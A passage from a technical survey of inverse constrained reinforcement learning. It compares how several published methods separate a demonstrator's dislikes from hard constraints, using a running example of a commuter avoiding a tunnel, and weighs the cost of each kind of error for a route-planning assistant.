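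The test is much less informative about human dislikes. It compares the inferred constraint with the true task reward and the true constraint, and an omitted dislike is part of neither. Suppose a demonstrator also disliked the left half of the room. TCL could include this dislike in the constraint, and the correlation with the task reward could stay near zero because the side of the room need not be related to the distance to the goal. The correlation with the true constraint would probably fall, but many other errors would lower it too. An omitted dislike can even cause leakage, as when the commuter's wish for a short drive ended up in the residual because of the tunnel. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the demonstrator a known dislike, leaving it out of the task features and correlating the inferred constraint with it.

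Jang and colleagues also ran TCL on a real robot arm. The arm learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. These demonstrations also came from a trained policy, so no person's habits or tastes could have influenced the result.

### Destinations as rewards

An earlier method restricts the reward even more tightly, to places the demonstrator is trying to reach. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to learn a task from one demonstration, including rules that apply during only part of it. For example, a robot passing a clamp along a pipe has to keep the two aligned, but only while they are together.

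The learner needs one demonstration, the layout of the surroundings and a list of spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the demonstration into parts, and give each part a subgoal chosen from the states that the demonstrator visited. The reward is 1 at the subgoal and 0 everywhere else.
2. Find the features that stayed roughly steady during each part. The candidate constraint keeps each of these features within a tolerance ζ of its average.
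3. Calculate how likely the demonstrator's actions would be for a noisy agent heading for that subgoal, with the constraint and without it.
4. Randomly revise the divisions, subgoals and constraints, favouring those that make the demonstration more likely, and repeat. The combination that comes up most often is the answer.

The number of parts isn't known in advance. A prior called a Dirichlet process favours a small number by making each observation more likely to join a part that already has many observations. An observation starts a new part with probability η/(*n* − 1 + η), where *n* is the number of observations and η is a setting. With η at 1 and 20 observations, the probability is 5 per cent.

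The reward therefore describes where the demonstrator is going, and the constraint describes how she gets there. Suppose the learner observes the commuter driving along the main road, and one of its features is whether she is above ground. It could explain why she avoided the tunnel with a constraint to stay above ground, or with an extra subgoal on the main road, as if she had wanted to stop there on the way. The prior makes extra subgoals less likely, which favours the constraint. Neither explanation allows her dislike of the tunnel to be weighed against travel time, because the agent must reach every subgoal and obey every constraint, however long it takes.

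A shortcut in the search makes false constraints more likely. To limit the number of combinations, Park and colleagues let each part have either a constraint on every steady feature or no constraint at all. If the commuter also stayed in the right-hand lane throughout, the learner would add a rule about lanes along with the rule about tunnels, provided the two together made her drive more likely.

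Park and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier IRL methods in simulated navigation and manipulation, and that a real robot arm generalised what it had learned from two tool-handling tasks. The rule suits fitting a clamp to a pipe because that task requires a constant alignment. It works less well for a commuter, since much of what stays constant about her drive is habit or taste.

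### Separate lists of features

The reward can depend on more than a destination if the designer decides beforehand which features belong to the reward and which belong to the constraints. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) does this for teams. Several demonstrators cooperate, and each of several learners sees only some of the demonstrations. The learners cannot share their demonstrations, perhaps for privacy, so they exchange estimates. The same rule separates reward from constraint when there is only one learner and one demonstrator.

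The learner starts with a list of reward features φᵣ and a list of cost features φ꜀. It models the reward as a weighted sum of the first list, with weights ωᵣ, and the cost *c* as a weighted sum of the second, with weights ω꜀ between 0 and 1. Liu and Zhu assume a budget of zero, so the constraint is hard. Learning consists of two nested problems:

$$\max_{\omega_c}\;\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal D}\gamma^t\log\pi_{\omega_c}(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad \pi_{\omega_c}=\arg\max_\pi H(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_r]=\hat\mu_r,\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\hat c .$$

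The inner problem, on the right, keeps the cost weights fixed and finds the most random policy whose average reward features and average cost match the demonstrations' averages, μ̂ᵣ and ĉ. Solving it also gives the reward weights ωᵣ and a multiplier λ on the cost, and the resulting policy maximises ωᵣ·φᵣ − λ*c* plus entropy. The outer problem then adjusts the cost weights to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible.

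The constraint enters the policy as a penalty, so whether it counts as a dislike or a constraint depends only on whether the feature is on the reward list or the cost list. For a commuter who took the tunnel on 3 of 200 mornings, the penalty is again about 5 units. It becomes a negative reward weight if tunnels are on the reward list, and a cost if they are on the cost list. If tunnels are on both lists, the learner can split the 5 units between them in any way without changing the fit.

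Liu and Zhu prove that their algorithm converges. The inner problem is convex, and after *K* steps each learner is within a multiple of 1/√(log *K*) of its optimum. In the outer problem, the learners come to agree on the cost weights and approach a stationary point, where no small change in the weights improves the likelihood to a first approximation. The outer problem is not convex, so this point may not be the best solution. The upper bound on the remaining error also shrinks as 1/√(log *K*), which is very slow. Halving the bound requires raising *K* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand inner steps to a trillion. The actual error may shrink much faster than the bound.

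These results concern the optimisation and assume that the designer's lists are correct, meaning that the demonstrators' true reward is a combination of the reward features and their true cost is a combination of the cost features. If a dislike of tunnels is on the wrong list, the algorithm converges just as reliably, but to the wrong description.

Liu and Zhu's later paper, *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (2023), handles demonstrations that arrive one after another and reverses the order of the two problems. The outer problem now estimates the reward, and the inner one learns the constraints and the policy. The paper proves that the learners agree on rewards, constraints and policies, and that their average local regret, which measures how far they are from a stationary point, shrinks towards zero as demonstrations arrive. The total constraint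 violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds *N*, at a rate of *N* to a power between ½ and 1. At a power of ¾, for example, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies the total by about 32 and cuts the average per round by about two thirds. These guarantees also do not establish whether the demonstrators avoided something because they disliked it or because a rule prohibited it.

### Fitting the reward first

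The most recent joint method also relies on features, but only for the reward. Shah and colleagues built it for records of several kinds of people, who have different preferences but face the same constraints. The method takes the number of kinds as input, but not which kind each person belongs to. It alternates between estimating which kind of person produced each trajectory, fitting reward weights for each kind by maximum entropy IRL, and adding constraints greedily, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does.

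The learner fits the reward weights before each search for constraints, so any avoidance that the features can express goes into the reward first, and a constraint has to explain what is left over. Take the commuter's 20 trips, with minutes as the only feature. Her average trip took 12.6 minutes, while a random choice among the three roads would average 12.3, so the fitted reward rises by about 0.06 units per minute, as if she slightly preferred longer drives. This reward predicts the tunnel on 29 per cent of mornings. Ruling the tunnel out gains 0.34 per trip, well above the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one of their tests, so the learner adds a ban.

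When the learner fits the reward again with the tunnel removed, it estimates a time penalty of 0.46 units per minute, close to the true 0.5. The false ban lets it recover her attitude to time, so both the reward and the constraint look sensible. If the reward included a tunnel feature, the learner would attribute her avoidance to the reward in the first round, and would mistake a real ban for a strong dislike.

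Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will mistake "a perfectly navigable tile that the experts simply disliked" for a wall. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would stop the algorithm from treating the tunnel as forbidden, but it would also make the algorithm miss a real ban that produced the same record.

The experiments tested the method on small grids with two kinds of simulated traveller. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and both had to stay out of water. The method marked the water as forbidden, along with several ordinary tiles that no traveller had visited. It also gave water a negative reward weight for both kinds of traveller, so the output represents the same avoidance as both a dislike and a constraint. Over 50 runs, an average of about 13 per cent of the inferred constraints were false, even though the features covered all the travellers'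 terrain preferences.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that take the reward as given. Recognising two kinds of traveller seems to explain little of this improvement. In the 50 runs, a version that assumed only one kind had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the full method, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Learning the reward may have mattered more, though the two tests were set up slightly differently.

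### Constraints that every allowed cost requires

All of these methods return a single division between reward and constraint. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) instead keep every division that fits the demonstrations. Their 2018 program used a known cost function to list places that were guaranteed unsafe. In the 2020 paper, the designer supplies a range of possible cost functions, and the program calls a place unsafe only if it must be unsafe under every one of them.

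The method assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change to it would lower the cost. Such a demonstration must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Write *c*_γ for the cost function with unknown parameters γ, and *g*_θ for the constraint with unknown parameters θ, where a positive value of *g*_θ means unsafe. Leaving out the constraints that the learner already knows, the conditions are

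$$\nabla c_\gamma(\xi)+\lambda\,\nabla g_\theta(\xi)=0, \qquad g_\theta(\xi)\le 0, \qquad \lambda\ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g_\theta(\xi)=0 .$$

If a small change to the demonstration ξ would lower its cost, a constraint must be blocking that change. Under the last condition, only a constraint whose boundary ξ touches can block it.

To test a place, the program assumes it is safe and searches for values of γ, θ and λ that satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrations. If none exist, the place is guaranteed unsafe. The program also runs the same search assuming the place is unsafe, and if none exist, the place is guaranteed safe. If both searches succeed, the program labels the place uncertain.

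Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure's conclusions are correct under its assumptions. The true cost and the true constraint always satisfy the conditions, so they are among the combinations that the program considers. Anything that is unsafe under every one of these combinations must therefore be unsafe in reality. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, that the description of the constraint's shape includes the true one, and that the true cost lies within the designer's range. The guarantee does not cover flawed demonstrations, although the results tended to stay cautious in practice.

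The choice of range can decide the whole result, and the motives a range includes matter more than its number of parameters. In one example, an agent moves around a rectangular obstacle. One range of costs has only two parameters, but they can be negative, so it includes an agent that wants its path to be as long as possible. Such an agent would take the same detour without any obstacle, so the program learns nothing about what is safe or unsafe. Another range has 20 parameters, all positive, so every cost in it penalises distance. With this range, the program recovers the obstacle exactly.

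A dislike of tunnels is such a motive. Local optimality gives no information about the commuter's tunnel, because no small adjustment to a trip by the main road leads into it. But suppose she never errs and the program compares all three roads. If the range contains only penalties that depend on time, the program will list the tunnel as guaranteed unsafe. It will do the same if the range allows a dislike equivalent to at most one minute of travel, since that can't explain why she chose a route two minutes longer. If the range allows two minutes or more, the program will report the tunnel's safety as uncertain, which is correct given her record.

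Chou and colleagues tested their method under uncertainty about the cost, using a simulated drone that carried a delicate load between buildings. The program had to infer 23 unknown constraint parameters from six computer-generated demonstrations. The true cost had six coefficients, all equal to 1, but the program was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each. It still handled the more complicated constraints better than the group's earlier method, which was given the exact cost. The true coefficients were well inside the range, so the test didn't show what happens when a demonstrator has a motive that the designer left out.

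Another experiment used five demonstrations in which people guided a robot bartender's arm in virtual reality. This time the program was given the objective, which was to minimize the distance that the arm's joints travel. It recovered the exact boundaries of the bar top and the cabinet, as well as a zone around the customer that the arm had to avoid because people can find close or sweeping movements aggressive. The learned limit around the customer is as strict as the one around the furniture. The arm cannot pass through the bar top, but a customer in a hurry might accept a closer pass in exchange for a faster drink.

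An uncertain result about a constraint is useful only if the planner can act on it. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), extracts the set of cost and constraint parameters consistent with the demonstrations and plans behaviour that adapts to the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

### The dividing rules compared

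Most recent methods still assume the reward is known, including the one in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which adapts a method designed for several tasks. The table shows how the joint methods would handle the commuter's dislike.

| Method | What the designer supplies | When an avoidance becomes a constraint | Where a dislike of tunnels ends up |
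|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Task features | When the task features cannot reproduce it | In the constraint, or in the task reward if tunnels are a task feature |
| Park and colleagues | Spatial features and a tolerance | When a feature stays steady and limiting it makes the actions more likely | In a constraint or an extra subgoal |
| Liu and Zhu (2022) | Separate reward and cost features | When the avoided feature is on the cost list | On whichever list includes tunnels |
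| Shah and colleagues | Reward features, number of kinds of people, threshold | When the fitted reward still predicts visits that nobody made | In the constraint, or in the reward if tunnels are a feature |
| Chou and colleagues (2020) | A range of costs and the shape of the constraint | When every allowed cost requires it | In the constraint, or "unsure" if the range includes a strong enough dislike |

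A real ban that left the same record would give the same result as the dislike in every row, because each method would receive the same inputs. Adding a tunnel feature to the reward prevents a false ban but also makes the learner mistake a real ban for a dislike. Chou and colleagues' method avoids both mistakes when the range is wide enough, but it doesn't settle whether the tunnel is banned or disliked. With the other methods, a designer who doesn't know why the commuter avoids the tunnel has to choose which of the two mistakes to risk when listing the features.

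## Evidence that separates a dislike from a prohibition

A designer who doesn't know why the commuter avoids the tunnel needs a situation in which a dislike and a ban lead to different behaviour. On ordinary mornings the tunnel saves her two minutes, too little to overcome even a mild dislike. The designer can learn more from one morning when the tunnel would save her much more time than from months of ordinary trips.

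### When the tunnel saves 25 minutes

Suppose accidents slow the main road to 35 minutes and the ring road to 38, while the tunnel still takes 10. If the commuter dislikes the tunnel as much as ten extra minutes of driving, she values the tunnel at −10, the main road at −17.5 and the ring road at −19. The maximum entropy model then predicts that she will take the tunnel with a probability of 99.93 per cent, whereas under a ban she would never take it.

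If she sits in the traffic, her choice that morning is about 1,480 times as likely under the ban as under the dislike. About 490 ordinary trips without the tunnel would shift the odds as far. An observer who still thought the dislike three times as likely as the ban after the first 20 trips would now think the ban about 500 times as likely as the dislike.

If she drives through the tunnel instead, that nearly rules out a ban, though people do break rules when enough is at stake. If she would break a real ban on one such morning in a hundred, a single trip through the tunnel favours a dislike over a ban by about 100 to 1.

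Choices are also more informative when the stakes are high, even if the commuter never errs. If she avoids the tunnel on the morning of the accidents, that choice rules out every dislike worth less than 25 minutes, whereas her choices on ordinary mornings rule out only those worth less than two.

Stronger dislikes survive the test:

| Size of the dislike | Chance that she takes the tunnel | How far one avoidance favours a ban |
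|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 1,480 to 1 |
| 20 minutes | 91% | 11 to 1 |
| 25 minutes | 45% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 6% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 40 minutes | 0.05% | 1.0005 to 1 |

A very strong dislike therefore still looks like a prohibition. Telling them apart requires a saving large enough to outweigh the dislike, and someone with a severe fear of tunnels may never have a morning when the tunnel saves that much.

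The calculation also assumes that she knows about the accidents. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she hasn't heard about them, she may take the main road for that reason alone, and seeing her avoid the other road once favours the ban over the ten-minute dislike by only about 20 to 1.

### A limit changes its price

Changing how much time the tunnel saves can also reveal a limit that is not a complete ban. On ordinary mornings, a rule allowing at most one tunnel trip in ten produces the same choices as a dislike worth 6 minutes. Suppose the same rule applies separately to mornings when the tunnel saves 25 minutes. She would still take it on one such morning in ten, which is what a dislike worth 29 minutes would produce. The equivalent dislike has grown by 23 minutes, exactly as much as the saving, whereas a real dislike would have stayed at 6 minutes.

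*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two demonstrators share a constraint but pursue different rewards, there may be no single penalty that makes both optimal when added to their rewards. A penalty that explains behavior on one task is then too weak or too strong for the other.

A learner could therefore test for a dislike by fitting one fixed penalty to all the tasks, then fitting a limit whose equivalent penalty may vary by task, and comparing the two fits. If the fixed penalty does just as well, a dislike is a good explanation. Lindner and colleagues ran something close to half of this test. One of their comparison methods was given every demonstrator's reward and learned a shared penalty, and it broke the constraints in their grid worlds. Their demonstrators were all under real limits, so the experiment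 shows how a fixed penalty fails when a constraint exists. The other half of the test would use demonstrators who share a dislike but are under no limit.

The test has little power to distinguish a complete ban from a strong dislike when no task gives the commuter enough reason to use the tunnel. In both cases the commuter never uses it, and any sufficiently large penalty fits this behavior.

### One constraint across many tasks

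In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks, such as an automated vehicle having to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Kim and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks, because a learner that sees only one task tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do.

Their method takes *K* tasks, each with a known reward *r*ᵢ and its own demonstrations. It looks for one cost function *c* that applies to all of them:

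$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_K>0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_i\big(J_c(\pi_i)-J_c(\pi_i^{E})\big)-\big(J_{r_i}(\pi_i)-J_{r_i}(\pi_i^{E})\big)\Big] .$$

Here *J* is again the expected total of either cost or the task's reward, and πᵢᴱ is the demonstrator's policy in task *i*. Each task has its own learned policy πᵢ and multiplier λᵢ, but all tasks share *c*. The algorithm discards any cost function under which a demonstrator's total cost would exceed zero. Like Anwar and colleagues' method, it then alternates between training policies and adjusting the constraint, but it trains a separate policy for each task and adjusts the constraint using data from all the tasks.

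Kim and colleagues ran their test on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost. The ten tasks combined two starting positions with different goals on the far side. A network trained on one task marked nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs, or taking the largest, didn't work either. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety.

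False walls disappear when another task takes the demonstrator through them. Likewise, one errand through the tunnel would remove a false ban on it, provided that negative costs elsewhere cannot offset the tunnel's cost. But errands on which the commuter avoids the tunnel strengthen the case for a ban.

The range of time savings matters more than the number of errands. Suppose on each of ten errands she can choose between the tunnel and one other road, and the tunnel saves 8 minutes. Avoiding it all ten times favours a ban over a ten-minute dislike by 23 to 1. Avoiding it once when it saves 18 minutes favours the ban by 56 to 1. If she never errs, the ten errands with 8-minute savings are no evidence, because her dislike would make her avoid the tunnel with or without a ban.

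Kim and colleagues describe their target as "a shared component of the demonstrator's objective". A rule against breaking plates fits that description, but so does a dislike that one person has in every task. A shared component is better evidence of a rule when the demonstrations come from different people, since their tastes are likely to differ. Even then, everyone may dislike the same thing, and some prohibitions aren't shared, such as a ban on tall vans, which applies to only some drivers.

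The separate penalty weights in the formula make it harder to tell a dislike from a prohibition, because the learner can fit a fixed weight or a changing one and its output need not indicate which. Kim and colleagues point out that, because of this freedom, the impossibility result about shared penalties does not apply to their method.

Sufficiently varied demonstrators can determine the constraint uniquely. If they all exactly reach the limit, each one's long-run frequencies of states and actions give a point on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. That boundary is flat, so enough independent points determine it, just as three points determine a plane. Kim and colleagues need as many such demonstrators as state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves. They also need the correct rewards. If a demonstrator stopped short of the boundary because of a dislike,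 her point lies inside the safe region and the learner draws the boundary in the wrong place.

They regard this condition as too strong for realistic problems and prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner sees enough of them, on average it will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much of the known reward. A learner that wrongly infers a ban on the tunnel can still meet this guarantee, because the commuter gives up the same two minutes on nearly every trip, and mornings when the tunnel would save 25 minutes may be too rare to affect the average.

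### Behaviour known to be safe

Lindner and colleagues do not assume that the rewards are known. They can do without this assumption because their method, CoCoRL, tries only to find behaviour that is certainly allowed, without explaining why the demonstrators avoided anything.

The method describes each policy by its expected features **f**(π), such as the share of trips that use each road. It assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features and that each of the *k* demonstrators stays within the limits. The safe set then consists of every policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs:

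$$S=\Big\{\pi \;:\; \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1\Big\} .$$

The cost of such a policy is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, so if none of those costs exceeds the limit, the policy's cost doesn't either. The proof doesn't use rewards, so the guarantee holds whatever the demonstrators dislike, and even if they choose badly.

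If one driver always takes the main road and another always takes the ring road, *S* contains every mixture of the two and excludes the tunnel. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside *S*, some combination of rewards and constraints makes the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe. The learner therefore treats everything outside *S* as forbidden, even behaviour that is permitted. This precaution is justified, but exclusion from *S* is not evidence of a ban, and a designer would be wrong to read the edge of *S* as the edge of what is permitted.

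If a single driver always used the tunnel, *S* would include the tunnel and every mixture of the three roads. But if the only recorded policy that uses the tunnel does so just on the one morning in ten when accidents occur, *S* allows the tunnel on at most a tenth of trips, like the budget described earlier.

The set grows to include everything useful if, in addition, the demonstrators' rewards and the rewards in later tasks come from the same distribution. Corners of the true safe set that no reward in that distribution favours never appear in the data, but no later task needs them either. A dislike shared by all the demonstrators can break this condition. If they all avoid the tunnel because they dislike it and a designer then writes a new reward based only on minutes, the new reward favours a corner that no demonstrator had reason to visit. The agent may then stay out of the tunnel when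 it would save two minutes, which suits the commuter, but it also stays out when the tunnel would save an hour.

Random errors would eventually reveal the missing corner, but the guarantee may require a very large number of demonstrators. For a safe set with ten corners and a 5 per cent chance of failure, about 1,060 perfectly optimal demonstrators are enough. With noisy demonstrators, three features, a noise parameter of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound exceeds 50 trillion. Both figures are upper bounds, so far fewer demonstrators may be enough.

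At a simulated road junction, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. It remained safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. IRL mostly avoided crashes, but it broke speed limits and came too close to other vehicles. When CoCoRL's optimiser could not find a policy inside a small safe set, the car waited in front of the junction by default and earned no reward. All the demonstrations were synthetic.

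Lindner and colleagues say that assuming known rewards is unrealistic for most driving. Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only recombine demonstrated behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. Both criticisms are fair in the commuter's case, because assuming known rewards can turn her dislike into a rule, and CoCoRL can leave the tunnel unused without establishing why she avoids it.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to learn a control barrier function, which defines a set of states in which a machine can always remain. A safety filter uses this function to change a planned action only as much as safety requires. The paper makes an assumption similar to that of a known reward, because it gives the learner a reference controller that supplies the action the demonstrator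 would take if safety did not matter.

The paper acknowledges that if the demonstrator departs from this controller in safe places, the learner will include the avoided states in the constraint. A pilot's preference for wide turns could thus lead the learner to prohibit safe airspace. In the four simulated tests, the learned filters outperformed two earlier methods, though on the drone task they reached the goal in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 98 per cent for a filter trained on the true safety labels. As in the experiments described earlier, the simulated demonstrators had no personal preferences.

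### Choosing what to observe

A learner may be able to arrange an informative situation instead of waiting for an accident to create one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that draws many possible constraints consistent with the data, then chooses start and goal positions for the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. For the commuter, the start and goal largely determine how much time the tunnel saves. But to separate a ban from a dislike, the algorithm would also have to account for uncertainty about her reward.

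Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose how the environment works, for example by moving walls or changing friction. The demonstrator's reward stays the same. For each available environment *P*, the learner calculates a matrix *H*ₚ that measures how much the demonstrator's choices there would change if the reward changed slightly. It adds up these matrices over past demonstrations to get *H*ₖ, and selects the environment with the largest

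$$g_k(P)=\big\| H_k^{\dagger/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{\dagger/2}\big\| ,$$

where † denotes a generalised inverse. The value is large when *P* would reveal parts of the reward about which earlier demonstrations revealed little. After a warm-up period, the bound on the learner's worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. In an environment outside that collection, an error remains for any part of the reward that no available environment could reveal.

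Villin and colleagues tested this on 100 small mazes. A version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. It often selected mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. With no goal to reach, a noisy demonstrator wanders at random if she values the other cells equally, so her wandering shows the learner that she does. If she still avoided one of them, the learner would know that the task was not the reason.

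The method models only rewards, so it would treat a ban as a very large dislike. When it is applied to the commuter, her choice of road gives *p*(1 − *p*) of information about the tunnel's penalty, where *p* is the probability that she takes the tunnel. If her dislike is worth ten minutes, this is 0.0145 on an ordinary morning and 0.25 when the tunnel saves about ten minutes and she is undecided. When it saves 25 minutes, the information falls to 0.0007, because she is almost certain to take it. A learner could therefore use savings close to her point of indifference to measure how much she minds the tunnel, but a large saving is better for finding out whether she will ever enter it.

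### Asking instead of watching

Experiments of this kind are impractical for many decisions. Closing two roads to learn about one commuter would be unreasonable, but an assistant can ask her to compare trips she has never made.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, learn constraints from such comparisons. The user sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and states roughly how far apart the groups are. For a trajectory *i* from a better group and *j* from a worse one, the model is

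$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta \bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta \bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta \bar R_j}} .$$

Here R̄ is the average reward per step, including the unknown penalties, and *m* is the margin between the two groups. With a larger *m*, the learner needs a larger difference in R̄ between the groups before the ranking becomes probable. The program tries several sets of margins and keeps those that reproduce the proportions the user gave. An ordinary comparison model has no *m*, so it learns that one violation is worse than another but not how much worse.

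In a simple navigation task, the true penalty was 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another. Papadimitriou and Brown supplied three groups of 60 demonstrations and specified that the second gap between groups was about four times the first. Adding this information about the gaps brought the estimated penalties much closer to the true ones. In two tests with walking robots, their method also located a boundary far more accurately than Gaurav and colleagues' method did. However, their method had an advantage in this comparison because it received 100 demonstrations labelled as bad, while the other method received none.

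The model still assumes that the task reward is known. Its yes-or-no variable for each feature records only whether the feature carries any extra penalty, so a dislike and a ban would both count as "yes". The size of the penalty is better evidence for telling them apart. A commuter who dislikes the tunnel as much as ten extra minutes of travel is indifferent between 10 minutes through the tunnel and 20 on the main road, and enough comparisons around that point would reveal the size of her dislike. If she rejects every tunnel trip, however slow the alternative, she has either a ban or a dislike too large for the questions to measure.

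The wording of a question determines whether the answer can separate a dislike from a prohibition. The answer to "Which trip would you prefer?" depends on a person's tastes, while the answer to "Which trip would you take?" also depends on what she is allowed to do.

| Question | Ten-minute dislike | Ninety-minute dislike | Ban, no dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you use the tunnel if it saved an hour? | Yes | No | No |
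| Would you use it to save an hour if nothing prevented you? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are you able and allowed to use it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Truthful answers to the last two questions separate all three cases, which observing ordinary mornings could not do, however many were observed. The answers also identify someone who is both banned from the tunnel and afraid of it. They don't identify a self-imposed rule, because a commuter who has promised herself never to use the tunnel is still able and allowed to use it. To check for such a rule, the assistant could also ask whether she would want to hear about an exception.

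Her answers are weaker evidence than her behaviour would be, because they can be ambiguous or wrong. "I never use the tunnel" may describe her habits or mean that she refuses to consider it. She may say that her van is too tall because she is embarrassed by a fear, or because she wrongly believes it is. She may also misjudge what she would do to save an hour, because imagining a delay is easier than sitting in one. Suppose 95 per cent of people under a ban would say no to the first question, and so would 10 per cent of people with a ten-minute dislike. A "no" then favours the ban by 9.5 to 1, far less than the 1,480 to 1 from one observed morning. Asking again adds little if she has the same reason to give the same wrong answer.

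Some evidence doesn't depend on her. A height sign or a list of traffic restrictions can settle whether her van may use the tunnel, and if she is mistaken about the limit, her answer won't match the sign. Liu and colleagues also mention research on learning from human interventions, such as a passenger stopping an automated car. Intervening at the tunnel entrance would show that she objects to going in, but she would still have to explain whether she was enforcing a rule or expressing a dislike.

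### Keeping several explanations open

These kinds of evidence are easier to combine if the learner keeps a probability for each explanation. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm returns one set of constraints. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead infers a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible constraints given the data. A planner can then be more careful about a probable constraint than an improbable one, and the learner can ask about the constraints it is least sure of.

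But as Lindner and colleagues note, the 2022 method assumes that the demonstrators' rewards are fully known. Its probabilities are therefore conditional on that reward, like the confidence levels discussed earlier. If the reward omits the commuter's dislike, the posterior probability of a ban can be close to 1, leaving no apparent reason to ask her about it.

The repair is to put the dislike *d* into the posterior together with the constraint set *C*:

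$$P(C,d\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(\mathcal D\mid C,d)\,P(C,d) .$$

In this illustration, five explanations of the commuter's behaviour start with equal probability. The first column of results uses her 20 ordinary trips, and the other two add one morning on which the tunnel saves 25 minutes.

| Explanation | After 20 ordinary trips | If she then avoids the tunnel | If she then uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
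| No dislike, no ban | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10-minute dislike | 19.9% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 20-minute dislike | 26.7% | 4.4% | 55.0% |
| 40-minute dislike | 26.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Ban | 26.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |

After the 20 ordinary trips, this posterior puts the probability of a ban at about one in four, and it can also guide what to ask next. If she avoids the tunnel when it would save 25 minutes, only the ban and the 40-minute dislike remain plausible. Another morning with the same saving would hardly separate them, but her choice when the tunnel would save an hour would. Asking whether she is allowed in the tunnel might also separate them, though whether that is worth interrupting her depends on how her answer would change what the assistant does.

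The posterior can mislead if the designer leaves a plausible explanation off the list. The 40-minute dislike and the ban are equally probable in the third column because their prior probabilities were equal, and neither the ordinary trips nor the morning of the accidents noticeably changed their ratio. Without the 40-minute dislike on the list, the same observations would have put the probability of a ban at 92 per cent.

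## Which options an assistant should offer under each error

An assistant that plans the commuter's drive has to decide what to suggest before it has learned why she avoids the tunnel. On a morning when accidents make the tunnel 25 minutes quicker than any other road, it can offer her the tunnel, withhold it, offer it with a warning that her van may not be allowed through, or ask her first. The best choice depends on how likely it is that her van is banned and how bad each mistake would be for her.

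### What each error costs the user

If the assistant mistakes her ten-minute dislike of the tunnel for a ban, it leaves the tunnel off its list, and she loses 15 minutes that morning even after allowing for her dislike. She may never find out, because nothing on the list shows that an option is missing.

Her behaviour can't correct the mistake either. Suppose she relies on the assistant for traffic news, so she never hears that the tunnel is clear and sits in the queue on the main road. If she had known the tunnel was clear, her choice would have favoured a ban over a dislike by 1,480 to 1. Because she didn't know, it is no evidence for either. A learner that overlooks her ignorance will still update by the full 1,480 to 1, and if it had given a ban a probability slightly above 50 per cent, it will now give it more than 99.9 per cent.

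If the assistant instead mistakes a prohibition for a dislike and recommends a banned tunnel, the driver may reach the entrance and have to turn back, or an automated van may hit the tunnel's roof. She will probably notice the mistake and correct it.

Mistaking a constraint for a dislike can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair never takes the train because his station has no lift. An assistant that infers he dislikes trains will stop looking for step-free stations and won't tell him when a lift opens. A transport authority that drew the same conclusion from travel records would see no demand for a lift, even from people who need one.

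### Weighing the two losses

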